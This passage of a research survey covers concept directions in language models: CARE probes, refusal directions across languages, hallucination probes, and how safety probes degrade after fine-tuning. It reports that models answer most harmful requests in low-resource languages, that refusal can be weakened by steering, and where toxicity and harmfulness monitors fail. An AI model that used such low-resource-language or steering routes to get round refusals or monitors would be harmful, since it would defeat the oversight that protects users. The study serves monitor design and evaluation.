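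*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) studies GroupDRO, a training method that minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. Each group combines a label with a suspected confound, such as waterbirds photographed on land. GroupDRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 10–40 percentage points in three applications, but only with strong regularisation or early stopping, because a network that fits its training data perfectly already fits every group. A linear probe with thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples can have the same problem.

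These methods also need many environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that, in a linear model, IRM finds the invariant classifier if there are more environments than dimensions of environment-dependent features. With fewer environments, IRM relies on those features. The results extend to alternatives such as V-REx. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and a researcher may have only two contexts to use as environments.

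Even a perfect invariant direction loses information if contexts encode the concept differently. Suppose the mean difference is $(1, 1)$ in one context and $(1, -1)$ in another, with a variance of 1 in each dimension. The shared direction $(1, 0)$ has an AUROC of 0.76 in both contexts. A direction fitted to only one context has an AUROC of 0.84 in that context but 0.50 in the other.

### CARE: a shared direction and a residual for each context

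Karlekar and colleagues try to keep both parts. Their method, Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE), needs a concept label $y$ and a context label $z$ for each training activation $h$. It learns one shared vector $w_0$ and one further vector $w_z$ per context. From each $w_z$ it removes the component along $w_0$, which leaves a residual $w_z^{\perp}$ at right angles to the shared vector. It then scales both to length 1, written $\hat w_0$ and $\hat w_z^{\perp}$, and adds their scores:

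$$c = \hat w_0 \cdot h + \hat w_z^{\perp} \cdot h + b$$

where $b$ is a constant that all contexts share. Training adjusts all the vectors together to minimise

$$\lambda_J\, \mathbb{E}_z[\ell(c, y)] + \lambda_E\, \mathbb{E}_z[\ell(\hat w_z^{\perp} \cdot h,\, y)] + \lambda_R\, \Omega$$

Here $\ell$ is the logistic regression loss and $\mathbb{E}_z$ averages over examples within each context and then over contexts. The joint loss, weighted by $\lambda_J$, trains the combined score to predict the concept. The term weighted by $\lambda_E$ trains each residual to predict the concept on its own, so that the residuals don't become useless. The optional $\Omega$ is an invariance penalty on the shared direction, in the style of IRM, V-REx or GroupDRO. Karlekar and colleagues choose the penalty and the weights on held-out data from the training distribution.

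The user can apply the shared direction alone when the context is unknown, or add the context's residual when it is known. Because both vectors have length 1, the combined direction always lies at 45 degrees to the shared one, so CARE can't reduce a residual's influence where it isn't needed.

### Breaking the link between concept and context

For refusal, the concept is whether a request is harmful, and the context is whether it is direct or adversarial, meaning disguised, for instance as role-play. In the training data, 95% of harmless requests were direct and 95% of harmful ones were adversarial. Karlekar and colleagues tested on data that kept, removed or reversed this link. The table gives accuracy in Gemma-2B.

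| Method | Link kept | Link removed | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 94.7% | 69.3% | 44.0% |
| Logistic regression | 94.5% | 70.8% | 46.5% |
| IRM | 94.3% | 71.4% | 47.5% |
| V-REx | 94.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| GroupDRO | 94.3% | 71.1% | 47.1% |
| CARE, shared direction | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| CARE, shared direction and residual | 96.7% | 70.4% | 43.4% |

The shared direction is a few points worse while the link holds and far better once it breaks. Adding the residual helps while the link holds but hurts once it breaks. An operator who compared the shared direction with the combined version on held-out data from the training distribution would choose the combined version, which does worst of all when the link reverses.

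The invariance methods hardly improve on logistic regression, and the design of the test helps to explain why. If harmful and harmless requests are equally common, a classifier that looks only at prompt style is right 95% of the time on both direct and adversarial requests. Its loss and best scale are the same in both contexts, so none of the three methods would rule it out. The GroupDRO baseline would have been stronger if it had grouped examples by label and context, as Sagawa and colleagues do, instead of by context alone. Harmful direct requests would then have been in their own group, where this classifier is always wrong.

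In other models, the results were uneven when the link was reversed. The contexts for grammatical number are simple phrases and phrases with a relative clause, as in the earlier experiment.

| Concept, model and layer | Difference in means | CARE, shared | CARE, shared and residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Qwen2.5-7B, layer 10 | 24.0% | 44.5% | 42.0% |
| Refusal, Qwen2.5-7B, layer 15 | 22.7% | 51.5% | 47.3% |
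| Number, GPT-2, layer 10 | 6.0% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| Number, Gemma-2B, layer 10 | 6.0% | 68.5% | 12.8% |
| Number, Ministral-3B, layer 10 | 6.0% | 79.4% | 6.1% |

In Qwen, CARE scores higher than every baseline but no better than chance. In Ministral, the combined direction scores about as well as a classifier would using only sentence structure, so the residuals seem to contain that confound.

Across all tasks, one of CARE's two versions was significantly the most accurate in 28 of 30 comparisons. That count uses whichever version did better on the test data, but an operator would have to choose one beforehand.

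### New groups and a new dataset

The toxicity experiments use statements about demographic groups, with the group as the context. Of the training statements, 65% were about LGBTQ people and 5% were about each of seven other groups. Karlekar and colleagues tested the directions on five groups missing from training: Jewish, Latino, Muslim and Native American people, and people with mental disabilities. No residual exists for a new group, so only the shared direction applies. It had the highest average accuracy in all three combinations of model and layer, and was the best method in 11 of the 15 individual comparisons.

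They also applied the refusal directions to 400 prompts from another dataset, WildGuard, half harmful and half adversarial. In Gemma-2B, the shared direction was 79.7% accurate, compared with 66.5% for the best baseline (V-REx) and 65.2% for the difference in means. Adding the residuals lowered CARE's accuracy to 64.7%. The baselines scored about as well here as they did when the link was removed, so much of the gap may come from the same confound. The advantage was smaller in Qwen, at 67.9% against 64.4% at layer 15 and 64.7% against 61.7% at layer 10.

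### Swapping the residuals

Karlekar and colleagues test whether a residual carries part of the concept by giving each example the residual of the wrong context and measuring how much accuracy falls. If the residuals contained nothing about the concept, swapping them would make no difference. In the two-dimensional example above, replacing $(0, 1)$ with $(0, -1)$ turns the correct direction for the first context into the correct one for the second, and the AUROC drops from 0.84 to 0.50.

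This test used semi-synthetic data, made by adding designed concept signals to real GPT-2 activations. Swapping barely reduced performance when only a shared direction carried the concept, reduced it modestly when shared and context-specific parts both did, and reduced it greatly when the context-specific parts were essential. In the most extreme case, where the two contexts had conflicting directions and nothing useful in common, CARE with the correct residuals was 92–96% accurate, while the best single direction reached 58%.

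A simpler baseline did nearly as well in that case, at 93%, by fitting ordinary logistic regression and then adding a perpendicular residual for each context. The synthetic confound was also much easier to ignore than a real one. Logistic regression was 99.7% accurate on the synthetic data with only a shared direction, even with the link reversed, but 19.2% accurate on real activations from the same layer in the grammatical-number test. The swap test therefore works as intended on data with a known structure, but this is weak evidence that CARE finds the true structure of a real concept.

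### The best reader is often not the best steerer

Karlekar and colleagues measure steering by how likely the original response is after steering, relative to its opposite, so a ratio below 1 means steering succeeded. One of CARE's versions had the lowest ratio in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the difference in means had the lowest in the other 11. The combined version often steered better than the shared direction, even where it was a much worse probe. On the reversed refusal data in Gemma-2B, the combined version's ratio was 0.006, compared with 0.010 for the shared direction and 0.044 for the difference in means.

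Part of this advantage may come from adding a longer vector, but length can't be the main reason. For refusal and toxicity, the combined version adds two perpendicular vectors at full strength, and their sum is about 1.4 times as long as one vector alone. The baseline that adds its residuals afterwards also pushes along two directions, and its ratio on the same data was 1.41.

The mismatch between accuracy and steering is clearest in GPT-2. At layer 10, the shared direction identified grammatical number in 84.5% of the reversed examples, but after steering with it, the correct verb form was still 11 times as likely as the wrong one. As described earlier, the difference in means steered successfully there despite its low accuracy. It was also the most effective way to make GPT-2 write toxic text. Steering with it at layer 9 raised the share of toxic continuations from 20% to 91%, compared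 with 57% for CARE's combined version.

A refusal direction that Andy Arditi and colleagues published in 2024 is another example. They chose it from many candidates because it had the greatest effect on behaviour. It was 50.0% accurate on WildGuard, no better than guessing, yet its steering ratio was 0.016. A misplaced threshold could explain the low accuracy.

Reading accuracy may not identify a single direction even for reading. Galeone and colleagues built two directions in Gemma-2-2B that both separated real from invented things almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was 0.11. Someone who needs both a monitor and a steering vector may do better to extract and test them separately.

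### What the context labels contribute

CARE needs a context label for every training example, and for every new input if the user wants to add a residual. Someone also has to decide which contexts matter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a similar point about GroupDRO, which cannot protect a group missing from the training data and may hide failures within a group defined too broadly.

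Karlekar and colleagues tested how much errors in these labels matter by flipping a random share of them in the grammatical-number data and retraining. Flipping half of the labels left them with no information about the context, but the shared direction still classified 88.0% of the reversed examples correctly in GPT-2, compared with 83.5% with clean labels. In Ministral, it classified 75.0% correctly, compared with 77.6% with clean labels.

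They present this as robustness to labelling errors. It also means the labels can't explain why the shared direction did so much better than logistic regression on this task. The gain may come from splitting the score between two perpendicular vectors of fixed length, which could let one vector capture the confound and the other capture the concept. Fitting the same two vectors without context labels would test this explanation. If it held for other concepts too, the shared direction would need much less preparation than CARE's design suggests.

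Yoo and Skapars also don't need context labels, because the language model that picks their principal components requires only one source dataset. They tried instead keeping the components that the original probe weighted most heavily, but these transferred no better than the full activations, so a high weight in one context was a poor predictor of transfer to another.

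## Using directions extracted in English on other languages

Most research on concept directions uses English text, but people write to chatbots in many other languages. Collecting labelled examples and extracting a new direction for each language takes a lot of work, so it would help if an English direction worked in all of them. Changing the language is an unusual test of transfer because it replaces nearly every token in the input while, ideally, keeping the meaning the same.

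### Why transfer is plausible

A multilingual model is trained on the same facts and requests in many languages, and it can save capacity by representing their meaning once. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that language models often share internal representations across languages and often use English as an intermediate step in reasoning.

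Suppose the sharing is perfect. The activation for a text in language $L$ is then roughly

$$h \approx m_L + y\,c$$

where $m_L$ depends only on the language, $y$ is 1 if the text shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and $c$ is the same in every language. The difference in means is $c$ in every language, but the score of a new text also includes the term $c \cdot m_L$, so a cutoff set on English text may be wrong for Thai.

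Studies of grammar give some evidence that languages share representations. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that probes for negation transferred with high accuracy between most pairs of four languages. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) tests probes that distinguish correct from incorrect subject–verb agreement in 17 languages, using the model XGLM-1.7B. Over all 272 ordered pairs, transfer accuracy fell as the languages became less alike in structure, with a correlation of −0.66. But in four languages the probe did no better than chance even on the language it was trained on, so part of the correlation may come from weak probes rather than different representations.

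### Parallel directions and class separation

An English direction works in another language only if it is roughly parallel to the direction that works there and the model separates positive from negative examples in that language. By the identity derived earlier, the English direction's separation equals the best possible separation in that language times the direction's similarity to the best probe for that language. Either factor can cause a poor score, as in this invented example.

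| Language | Similarity to the best probe | Best possible separation | AUROC of the English direction | AUROC of a refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Language A | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Language B | 0.33 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

Extracting a new direction would solve the problem in language B but would not help in language A, where an operator would have to try another layer or model.

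### Human values in sixteen languages

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*. They studied seven concepts: commonsense morality, deontology, utilitarianism, fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. They used Google Translate to translate English datasets for each concept into 15 other languages, then computed a difference in means for every concept and language. They tested three model families: LLaMA2-chat, whose training text is about 90% English; Qwen-chat, trained mainly on Chinese and English; and BLOOMZ, which is more evenly multilingual.

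They tested each vector by counting how often the positive text in a pair scored higher than the negative one, so guessing would give 50%. Even the smallest models averaged more than 65% across the seven concepts in every language known to be in their training data. The lowest result came from BLOOMZ-560M in Chichewa, which makes up 0.00007% of that model's training text. The largest BLOOMZ model, with 7 billion parameters, exceeded 81% in 10 of its 12 languages. Each figure is for the best-performing layer, so it is somewhat inflated.

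Vectors for the same concept in different languages were most similar in the middle layers. In the 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ model, the four languages with the least training data (Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa) had the vectors least similar to those of the remaining languages. Tamil and Telugu, which are related, still had vectors very similar to each other, as did Swahili and Chichewa. Among languages with comparable amounts of training data, those closer in ancestry and syntax generally had more similar vectors.

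Xu and colleagues counted transfer as successful when the source language's vector did at least as well on the target language as the target's own vector. By this measure, vectors in LLaMA2 and Qwen transferred mostly from languages with more training data to languages with less. In BLOOMZ, they transferred in both directions, except for the languages with extremely little data.

This way of counting favours transfer into languages whose own vectors are less accurate. Suppose an English vector is 75% accurate on Swahili, where the Swahili vector is only 70% accurate. The English vector counts as transferring. If the Swahili vector is 85% accurate on English, where the English vector is 90% accurate, it counts as failing. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the bias but report that the accuracy of a language's own vector doesn't fully determine the outcome.

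The LLaMA2 results also show that ordinary cosine similarity can be a poor guide to how well vectors transfer. In the 7B model, English vectors were less similar to other languages' vectors than those vectors were to one another, but they still worked well on other languages. English vectors steered LLaMA2's responses to harmful requests in 11 other languages almost as effectively as each language's own vectors did.

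### Refusal in fourteen languages

Wang and colleagues built PolyRefuse, a dataset for studying refusal across languages, by using Google Translate to translate English prompts from earlier refusal research into 13 other languages, including German, Korean, Thai and Yoruba. In each language, they kept the harmful prompts that the model tended to refuse, then subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless prompts from the average on 128 harmful ones. The resulting vector mixes harmfulness with refusal, and other contrasts can give different refusal directions even within one language.

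The vectors were nearly parallel across languages in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Intervening with the English direction changed how often the models refused harmful requests in the other languages.

Translation may exaggerate how parallel the directions are. The harmful and harmless prompts in PolyRefuse come from different English datasets, which probably differ in style and subject as well as in harm. Translating the prompts carries these differences into every language, so the directions could be parallel partly because they all reflect them.

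Wang and colleagues measured class separation with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let $a$ be its average distance to the other prompts in its class, and $b$ its average distance to the prompts in the other class. The score is the average over all prompts of

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

It is close to 1 for tight clusters that are far apart and close to 0 for overlapping ones. The last column gives the share of 572 harmful test prompts that Llama answered.

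| Language | Separation in Llama-3.1-8B | Separation in Qwen2.5-7B | Separation in Gemma-2-9B | Harmful prompts Llama answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 0.389 | 0.306 | 1.9% |
| German | 0.218 | 0.241 | 0.288 | 3.5% |
| Thai | 0.241 | 0.214 | 0.276 | 10.0% |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 0.196 | 0.283 | 11.9% |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 0.288 | 0.230 | 82.9% |

All three models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones most clearly in English. Wang and colleagues conclude that models answer harmful requests in other languages because they don't separate those requests clearly enough from harmless ones. As evidence, they report that the harmful prompts a model answered lay between the prompts it refused and the harmless ones.

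But the scores poorly predict which languages are vulnerable. By this measure, Llama separates harmful from harmless prompts better in Yoruba than in German, yet it answered 83% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's score to its harmful prompts forming a compact group, even though that group is not well separated from the harmless prompts.

### Recognising harm without refusing

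A low silhouette score doesn't rule out a good direction, because the score is based on distances, which depend on every difference between prompts. Suppose activations vary independently in 100 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the class means are 5 apart along one of them. Two prompts from the same class are then about 14.1 apart and two from different classes about 15.0, which gives a silhouette score of about 0.06. A probe along that dimension would still have an AUROC above 0.999.

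*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that harmfulness could be read from the activations across 23 languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of them. Some models still answered many harmful requests in languages where the AUROC was high, which is evidence against the idea that weak representations explain the missing refusals. However, the harmfulness scores were smaller in languages with less training data.

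Smaller scores could prevent refusal without changing how the prompts are ranked. Suppose a model refuses when the harmfulness score exceeds 3. English harmless prompts average 0 and harmful ones average 5, both with a standard deviation of 1, so the model refuses 98% of the harmful ones. In another language, all the scores are 40% as large. The AUROC doesn't change, but harmful prompts now average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and fewer than 1% exceed 3. A monitor could correct for this by using a separate cutoff for each language.

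The two accounts may describe different stages of processing. Wang and colleagues measured separation at the layer from which they took the refusal direction, and they note that the model must detect harm before it can trigger a refusal. The model might detect harm well in an earlier layer but pass too little of that signal to later layers.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) describes Yoruba as the only language in PolyRefuse clearly short of both text and language tools. Ivanova therefore added three more: Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Farsi). Ivanova tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In the table, compliance is the share of harmful prompts the model did not refuse.

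| Language | Separation (silhouette score) | Harmful compliance | Compliance after strengthening refusal with the English direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 5% | – |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24% | 1% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92% | 43% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 88% | 41% |

Here refusal does rise with separation, and Yoruba fits the pattern, with a separation of 0.085 and compliance of 61.5%. Ivanova infers from the last column that the English direction has limited ability to induce safe behaviour in Bashkir and Tajik.

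Whether the effect looks weak in Bashkir and Tajik depends on the scale. Compliance fell by 47 percentage points in Bashkir and 49 in Tajik, but by only 23 in Belarusian, where it started at 24%. As a share of the starting rate, the fall was 96% in Belarusian and 53% in the other two. Odds account for the limits at 0% and 100%, much as steerability does by using logits. The odds of compliance fell by a factor of roughly 30 in Belarusian, 15 in Tajik and 11 in Bashkir. The English direction thus had a strong effect in all three languages, and much of the difference in final compliance rates comes from the different starting rates.

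The angles between the directions seem at first to contradict this. At the layer where Ivanova extracted the English direction, the Belarusian direction was nearly parallel to it, but the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular (cosine −0.01). Sampling noise probably doesn't explain this. If the silhouette score of 0.046 describes the full activations, the noise formula from earlier implies that two Bashkir directions, extracted from different sets of 128 prompts per class, would have a cosine of about 0.93.

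The choice of layer is a more likely explanation. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at about layers 35–40, and the Tajik direction at about layers 20–25, but the comparison used layer 30. The effect of steering also depends on how later layers respond, so the English direction can strengthen refusal of a Bashkir prompt without being parallel to the Bashkir direction.

### Ceiling effects

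Ivanova also extracted directions in the new languages and tested whether interventions with them could weaken refusal. In Tajik the model already complied with 92% of harmful prompts, so even a perfectly effective direction could raise compliance by only 8 points. This is a ceiling effect, and it can make an effective direction look useless. Conversely, a useless direction can look effective, because compliance is high after the intervention whatever the direction did. Ivanova corrects for both problems by dividing the change by the room that was left:

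$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

A $\Delta$ of 1 means the intervention removed all remaining refusals, and 0 means it had no effect. For the English direction, $\Delta$ was about 0.8 in Bashkir and 0.9 in Tajik, although raw compliance rose by only 10 and 7 points. The Belarusian direction also worked well in most languages. The Tajik direction scored 0.00 in Tajik, and the Bashkir direction scored −1.30 in Bashkir, meaning the model refused more often than before. Ivanova concludes that directions from these two languages, where the model refuses least, don't reliably transfer to any language.

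The Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English, with a $\Delta$ of 0.01, but the Tajik direction transferred partly. Applying the formula to Ivanova's compliance rates for the Tajik direction gives a $\Delta$ of 0.30 on English and 0.63 on Belarusian. The correction also magnifies noise when compliance has little room to rise. For the Tajik direction in Tajik, the 95% confidence interval for compliance runs from 90% to 94%, which corresponds to values of $\Delta$ from about −0.26 to 0.26.

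The weak directions may be partly due to the extraction method. It keeps harmful prompts that the model tends to refuse, then chooses the layer and token where the direction has the most effect on refusal. If the model refuses almost nothing in a language, there is little evidence for choosing a layer or token. Fixing both in advance would help show whether the model lacks a usable refusal direction in Tajik or the method failed to find one.

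All these results come from one model, and Ivanova notes that the shifts between layers may be specific to Qwen. Errors in the machine translations may also have affected the results. Ivanova, who lacks native command of the three languages, checked the translations using a knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about Bashkir. If a translation garbles a harmful request, the request may no longer be harmful. The model would then have no reason to refuse, but the test would count its answer as compliance, and the prompt's activation would probably lie closer to those of harmless prompts. Bad translations could therefore raise compliance, lower separation and distort the extracted direction. Bashkir and Tajik show this pattern. Bad translations are unlikely to explain all of it, but native speakers would have to check the prompts to establish how much they explain.

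### Hallucination probes

Hallucination probes predict whether a model's answer is false or lacks support in the source the model was given. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) reports that probes trained on English did worse in German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu than probes trained on each of those languages. Pooling training data from all five languages closed most of the gap.

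*MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) tested a more elaborate detector on question-answering data that Gemini had translated from English. For Mistral-7B on the HaluEval benchmark, the detector's AUROC was 0.984 in English, 0.962 in French, 0.891 in Bangla and 0.785 in Amharic. The detector feeds statistics from many layers into a neural network and then into an ensemble of classifiers, so it isn't a direction. The paper doesn't make clear whether the detector was trained only on English. If it was trained on the other languages too, the decline measures how well a detector can work in each language rather than transfer from English.

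*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) tested linear probes on Hinglish, the mix of Hindi and English within a sentence that many people in India use. Singh took 2,242 Hindi questions with their source passages and replaced some of the nouns, verbs and other content words with English ones, aiming for 40%. Probes trained on pure Hindi or pure English then predicted whether three models' answers to the Hinglish questions were faithful to the passage, with AUROCs from 0.876 to 0.991. The Hindi-trained probes did better than the English-trained ones in all six combinations of model and token position.

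Singh suggests that the Hindi probes did better because the artificial Hinglish keeps Hindi grammar. But every Hinglish question is also an altered copy of a Hindi question in those probes' training data, so they may have partly learned which questions a model gets wrong. Testing the probes on Hinglish versions of new questions would be fairer.

The English-trained probes also did surprisingly well on Hinglish, with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.94. These were higher than the AUROCs of probes trained and tested on English for the same model and token position. A direction can do better in another language than in the one it was extracted from if the classes are easier to separate there. For Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of the prompt, the English probe had an AUROC of 0.876 on Hinglish and a Hinglish probe had 0.962. Converting both to separations between the classes gives a similarity of only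 about 0.65, so the English probe's high AUROC is due in large part to the Hinglish data being easy to classify.

A probe may be able to score well on this data by predicting the language of the answer. Singh labelled an answer as faithful if enough of its words matched a reference answer, so a correct answer in English would fail if the reference was in Hindi. Mistral answered 60.9% of the English questions faithfully but fewer than 1% of the Hindi and Hinglish ones, so its AUROC of 0.991 is based on about 20 positive examples.

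### Logical validity

An argument can be invalid even when its conclusion sounds right, as in "All roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly." Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, trained linear probes to predict whether English syllogisms like this were valid. They tested the probes on translations into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Russian, Chinese, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, and used them to steer the models' answers.

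| Model | English probe on English | English probe on the nine other languages | Model's answers in those languages, unsteered | Model's answers in those languages, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.3% | 87.1% | 65.3% | 83.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.4% | 91.7% | 67.4% | 82.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 93.2% | 80.6% | 60.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.7% | 82.7% | 57.6% | 77.0% |

The probes were 6 to 13 points less accurate outside English but still more accurate than the models' own answers. The steering method uses the probe to classify an argument as valid or invalid, then moves the activation $a$ toward $C$, the average activation of correctly answered English arguments in that class. The new activation is $a + \alpha(C - a)$, which equals $C$ at the strength used in the experiments, $\alpha = 1$. Steering therefore overwrites whatever the activation encoded about the particular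 argument, and the model's answer largely follows the probe's classification.

When the probe was right, the steered models answered correctly 97–100% of the time in the other languages. This is good evidence that steering with the English averages transfers to those nine languages. Maraia and colleagues identify the English-trained probe as the bottleneck. When it did badly, steering could lower accuracy. Mistral's accuracy rose from 60% to 85% in Spanish but fell from 59% to 50% in Telugu and from 61% to 57% in Bengali.

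### Figurative language

Harm and validity should mean much the same in translation, but idioms and irony depend heavily on the language. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. They used figurative examples that people had annotated in each language, not translations. For each language and figure of speech, they subtracted the average activation on literal image captions from the average on figurative text. They then used the resulting directions to steer four models as they continued a plain caption in another language.

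Across 408 combinations of model, source language, target language and figure of speech, the share of continuations with the intended figure rose from 12.1% to 20.4%. The gain was statistically significant in 233 combinations, and 6 showed a significant loss. The average gain was 17.2 percentage points for metaphor, 5.6 for idiom, 5.1 for irony and 1.0 for sarcasm.

A language could be a good source of directions but a poor target. In Qwen3-8B, directions from Bengali raised the rate in other languages by 18.9 points on average, but directions from other languages lowered it in Bengali by 0.6 points. German was the reverse, with gains of 6.7 points as a source and 19.4 as a target. Part of the problem in Bengali seems to be the model's limited ability to write figuratively in that language. When the prompt explicitly asked for the figure of speech in Bengali, Qwen3-8B produced it 20.8% of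 the time. Ministral produced it 61.1% of the time and also responded better to steering in Bengali.

To look for a shared component, Liu and colleagues averaged the directions from all languages except the target. Steering with this average did at least as well as steering with the target's own direction in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language. They also removed the component along this average from the target's own direction and steered with what was left, at the same length as the full direction. This did worse than the full direction in all 24 combinations. Averaging probably helps because the parts specific to each language tend to cancel, just as pooling datasets tends to cancel the parts specific to each dataset.

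The shared component may not be specific to one figure of speech. All the directions come from contrasting figurative text with image captions, so they may also encode a livelier style or a different genre. In a test on English and Chinese, averages of the directions for the other figures of speech also increased use of the intended one. Average gains remained positive when Liu and colleagues replaced the captions with literal examples from the figurative datasets, so the captions can't fully explain the gains.

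### What translated test sets cannot show

Apart from the work on figurative language, nearly all the tests of meaning here use material translated from English. Translation is useful because it holds the content fixed, so a change in the score must come from the language or the translation. But the translated examples also keep the labels given to the English originals. A probe that agrees with those labels has learned to recognise translated versions of English examples, which may not match what speakers of the other language mean by the concept.

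Using translated test data matters little for facts such as whether Paris is in France, but it matters a great deal for fairness or toxicity. Xu and colleagues give the example of deontology, the ethics of duty, where some cultures emphasise individual responsibility and others social obligations. An English direction could score 100% on translated data in a language whose speakers would reject many of the labels. The translated test sets also contain no insults, stereotypes or dangerous requests specific to another culture, because nobody wrote them in the English originals, so a toxicity monitor could pass every translated test and still miss the slurs people use in a given country.

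Testing for this requires examples that native speakers have written and labelled, ideally alongside translated ones on similar subjects. If an English direction works on the translations but fails on the native examples, the failure is unlikely to come from the model representing the language poorly. Xu and colleagues suggest that such errors could be informative, since an English direction may misclassify text in another language precisely where the two cultures' values differ.

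## Applying a base model's directions to its fine-tuned and quantized versions

After releasing a model, developers usually fine-tune it for a new purpose or quantize it to run on cheaper hardware. Anyone with a probe for the original model then has to decide whether to trust that probe on the new version. The probe is easy to try because the new version starts as a copy of the original.

### Why the old vector still fits

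Separately trained models need not use the same coordinates. The 17th number in an activation may help encode tense in one model and do something unrelated in another. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so before the first training step every layer and coordinate has the same role in both models. The base model's directions can therefore be used in the fine-tuned model without a map between the two, provided training doesn't change those roles too much.

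Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) keeps each weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a square matrix of width 4,096, an adapter of rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, and the rounding errors slightly change the activations.

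If an update changes the activation for prompt $x$ from $h$ to $h + \delta(x)$, the score on a frozen direction $w$ becomes

$$w \cdot h + w \cdot \delta(x)$$

If the second term is the same for every prompt, only the cutoff is wrong. The AUROC falls when the term narrows the gap between the classes or spreads out the scores within them. A change orthogonal to $w$ doesn't affect the score, regardless of its size.

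### Twelve updates and four kinds of probe

Duan tested frozen probes on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. All the probes read the last token of the prompt. Three kinds detect harmful requests, personal data and high-stakes situations, with the high-stakes examples drawn from synthetic templates. A fourth kind, called refusal-compliance, uses XSTest to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound unsafe.

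Five of the twelve updates are forms of quantization. Three are LoRA adapters, trained on general instructions, on safety, and on rewriting text to remove personal data. Another three merge those adapters into the weights, and the last is a safety adapter trained on top of a 4-bit model (QLoRA). With six layers and five probes per layer, there would be 2,880 cases, but three of the quantized versions did not exist for Gemma, which leaves 2,520.

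| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
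| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The difference between quantization and fine-tuning is large enough to trust, but the percentages are less precise than you would expect from 2,520 cases. Merging an adapter barely changes what the model computes, and the merged and unmerged versions failed on almost exactly the same cases, so there are effectively eight distinct fine-tuned models, each measured many times. The higher figure for QLoRA is also hard to interpret, because it comes from safety training alone, while the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of training.

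The probes differed a good deal in how well they survived.

| Probe | Median AUROC before the update | Median change | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Median loss of detections at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 10.0 points |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 11.7 points |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 3.3 points |

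These rates include quantization, which accounts for only 16 of the 768 large drops. The personal-data probes must therefore have lost 0.05 or more in at least 82% of the fine-tuning cases.

Part of the sevenfold spread comes from applying the same criterion, a fall of 0.05, to every probe. By the transfer formula, a probe that starts at 0.993 has to lose about 35% of the separation between the classes to fall that far, while one that starts at 0.848 has to lose only 19%. The personal-data probe would probably still be the worst on a fairer scale, since its median loss of separation is also the largest. At a strict false alarm rate, though, the high-stakes probe loses the most detections.

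Duan suggests that personal data is a fine-grained feature of the text, encoded along low-variance directions that training easily displaces. In a smaller follow-up, the personal-data probe's AUROC fell by 0.13–0.15 under all three updates tested, whatever they were meant to teach, so the main reason can't be that some updates trained the models specifically to handle personal data differently. Safety training also left the refusal-compliance probe fairly stable, so changing a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the related probe.

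### The information moves but survives

Retraining the probes on the updated activations recovered nearly all of the loss. Three safety adapters trained with different random seeds caused similar losses, so a single unlucky training run doesn't explain the result. The choice of token doesn't explain it either, because in 12 cases where Duan compared the two, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 and probes that read the prompt lost 0.030.

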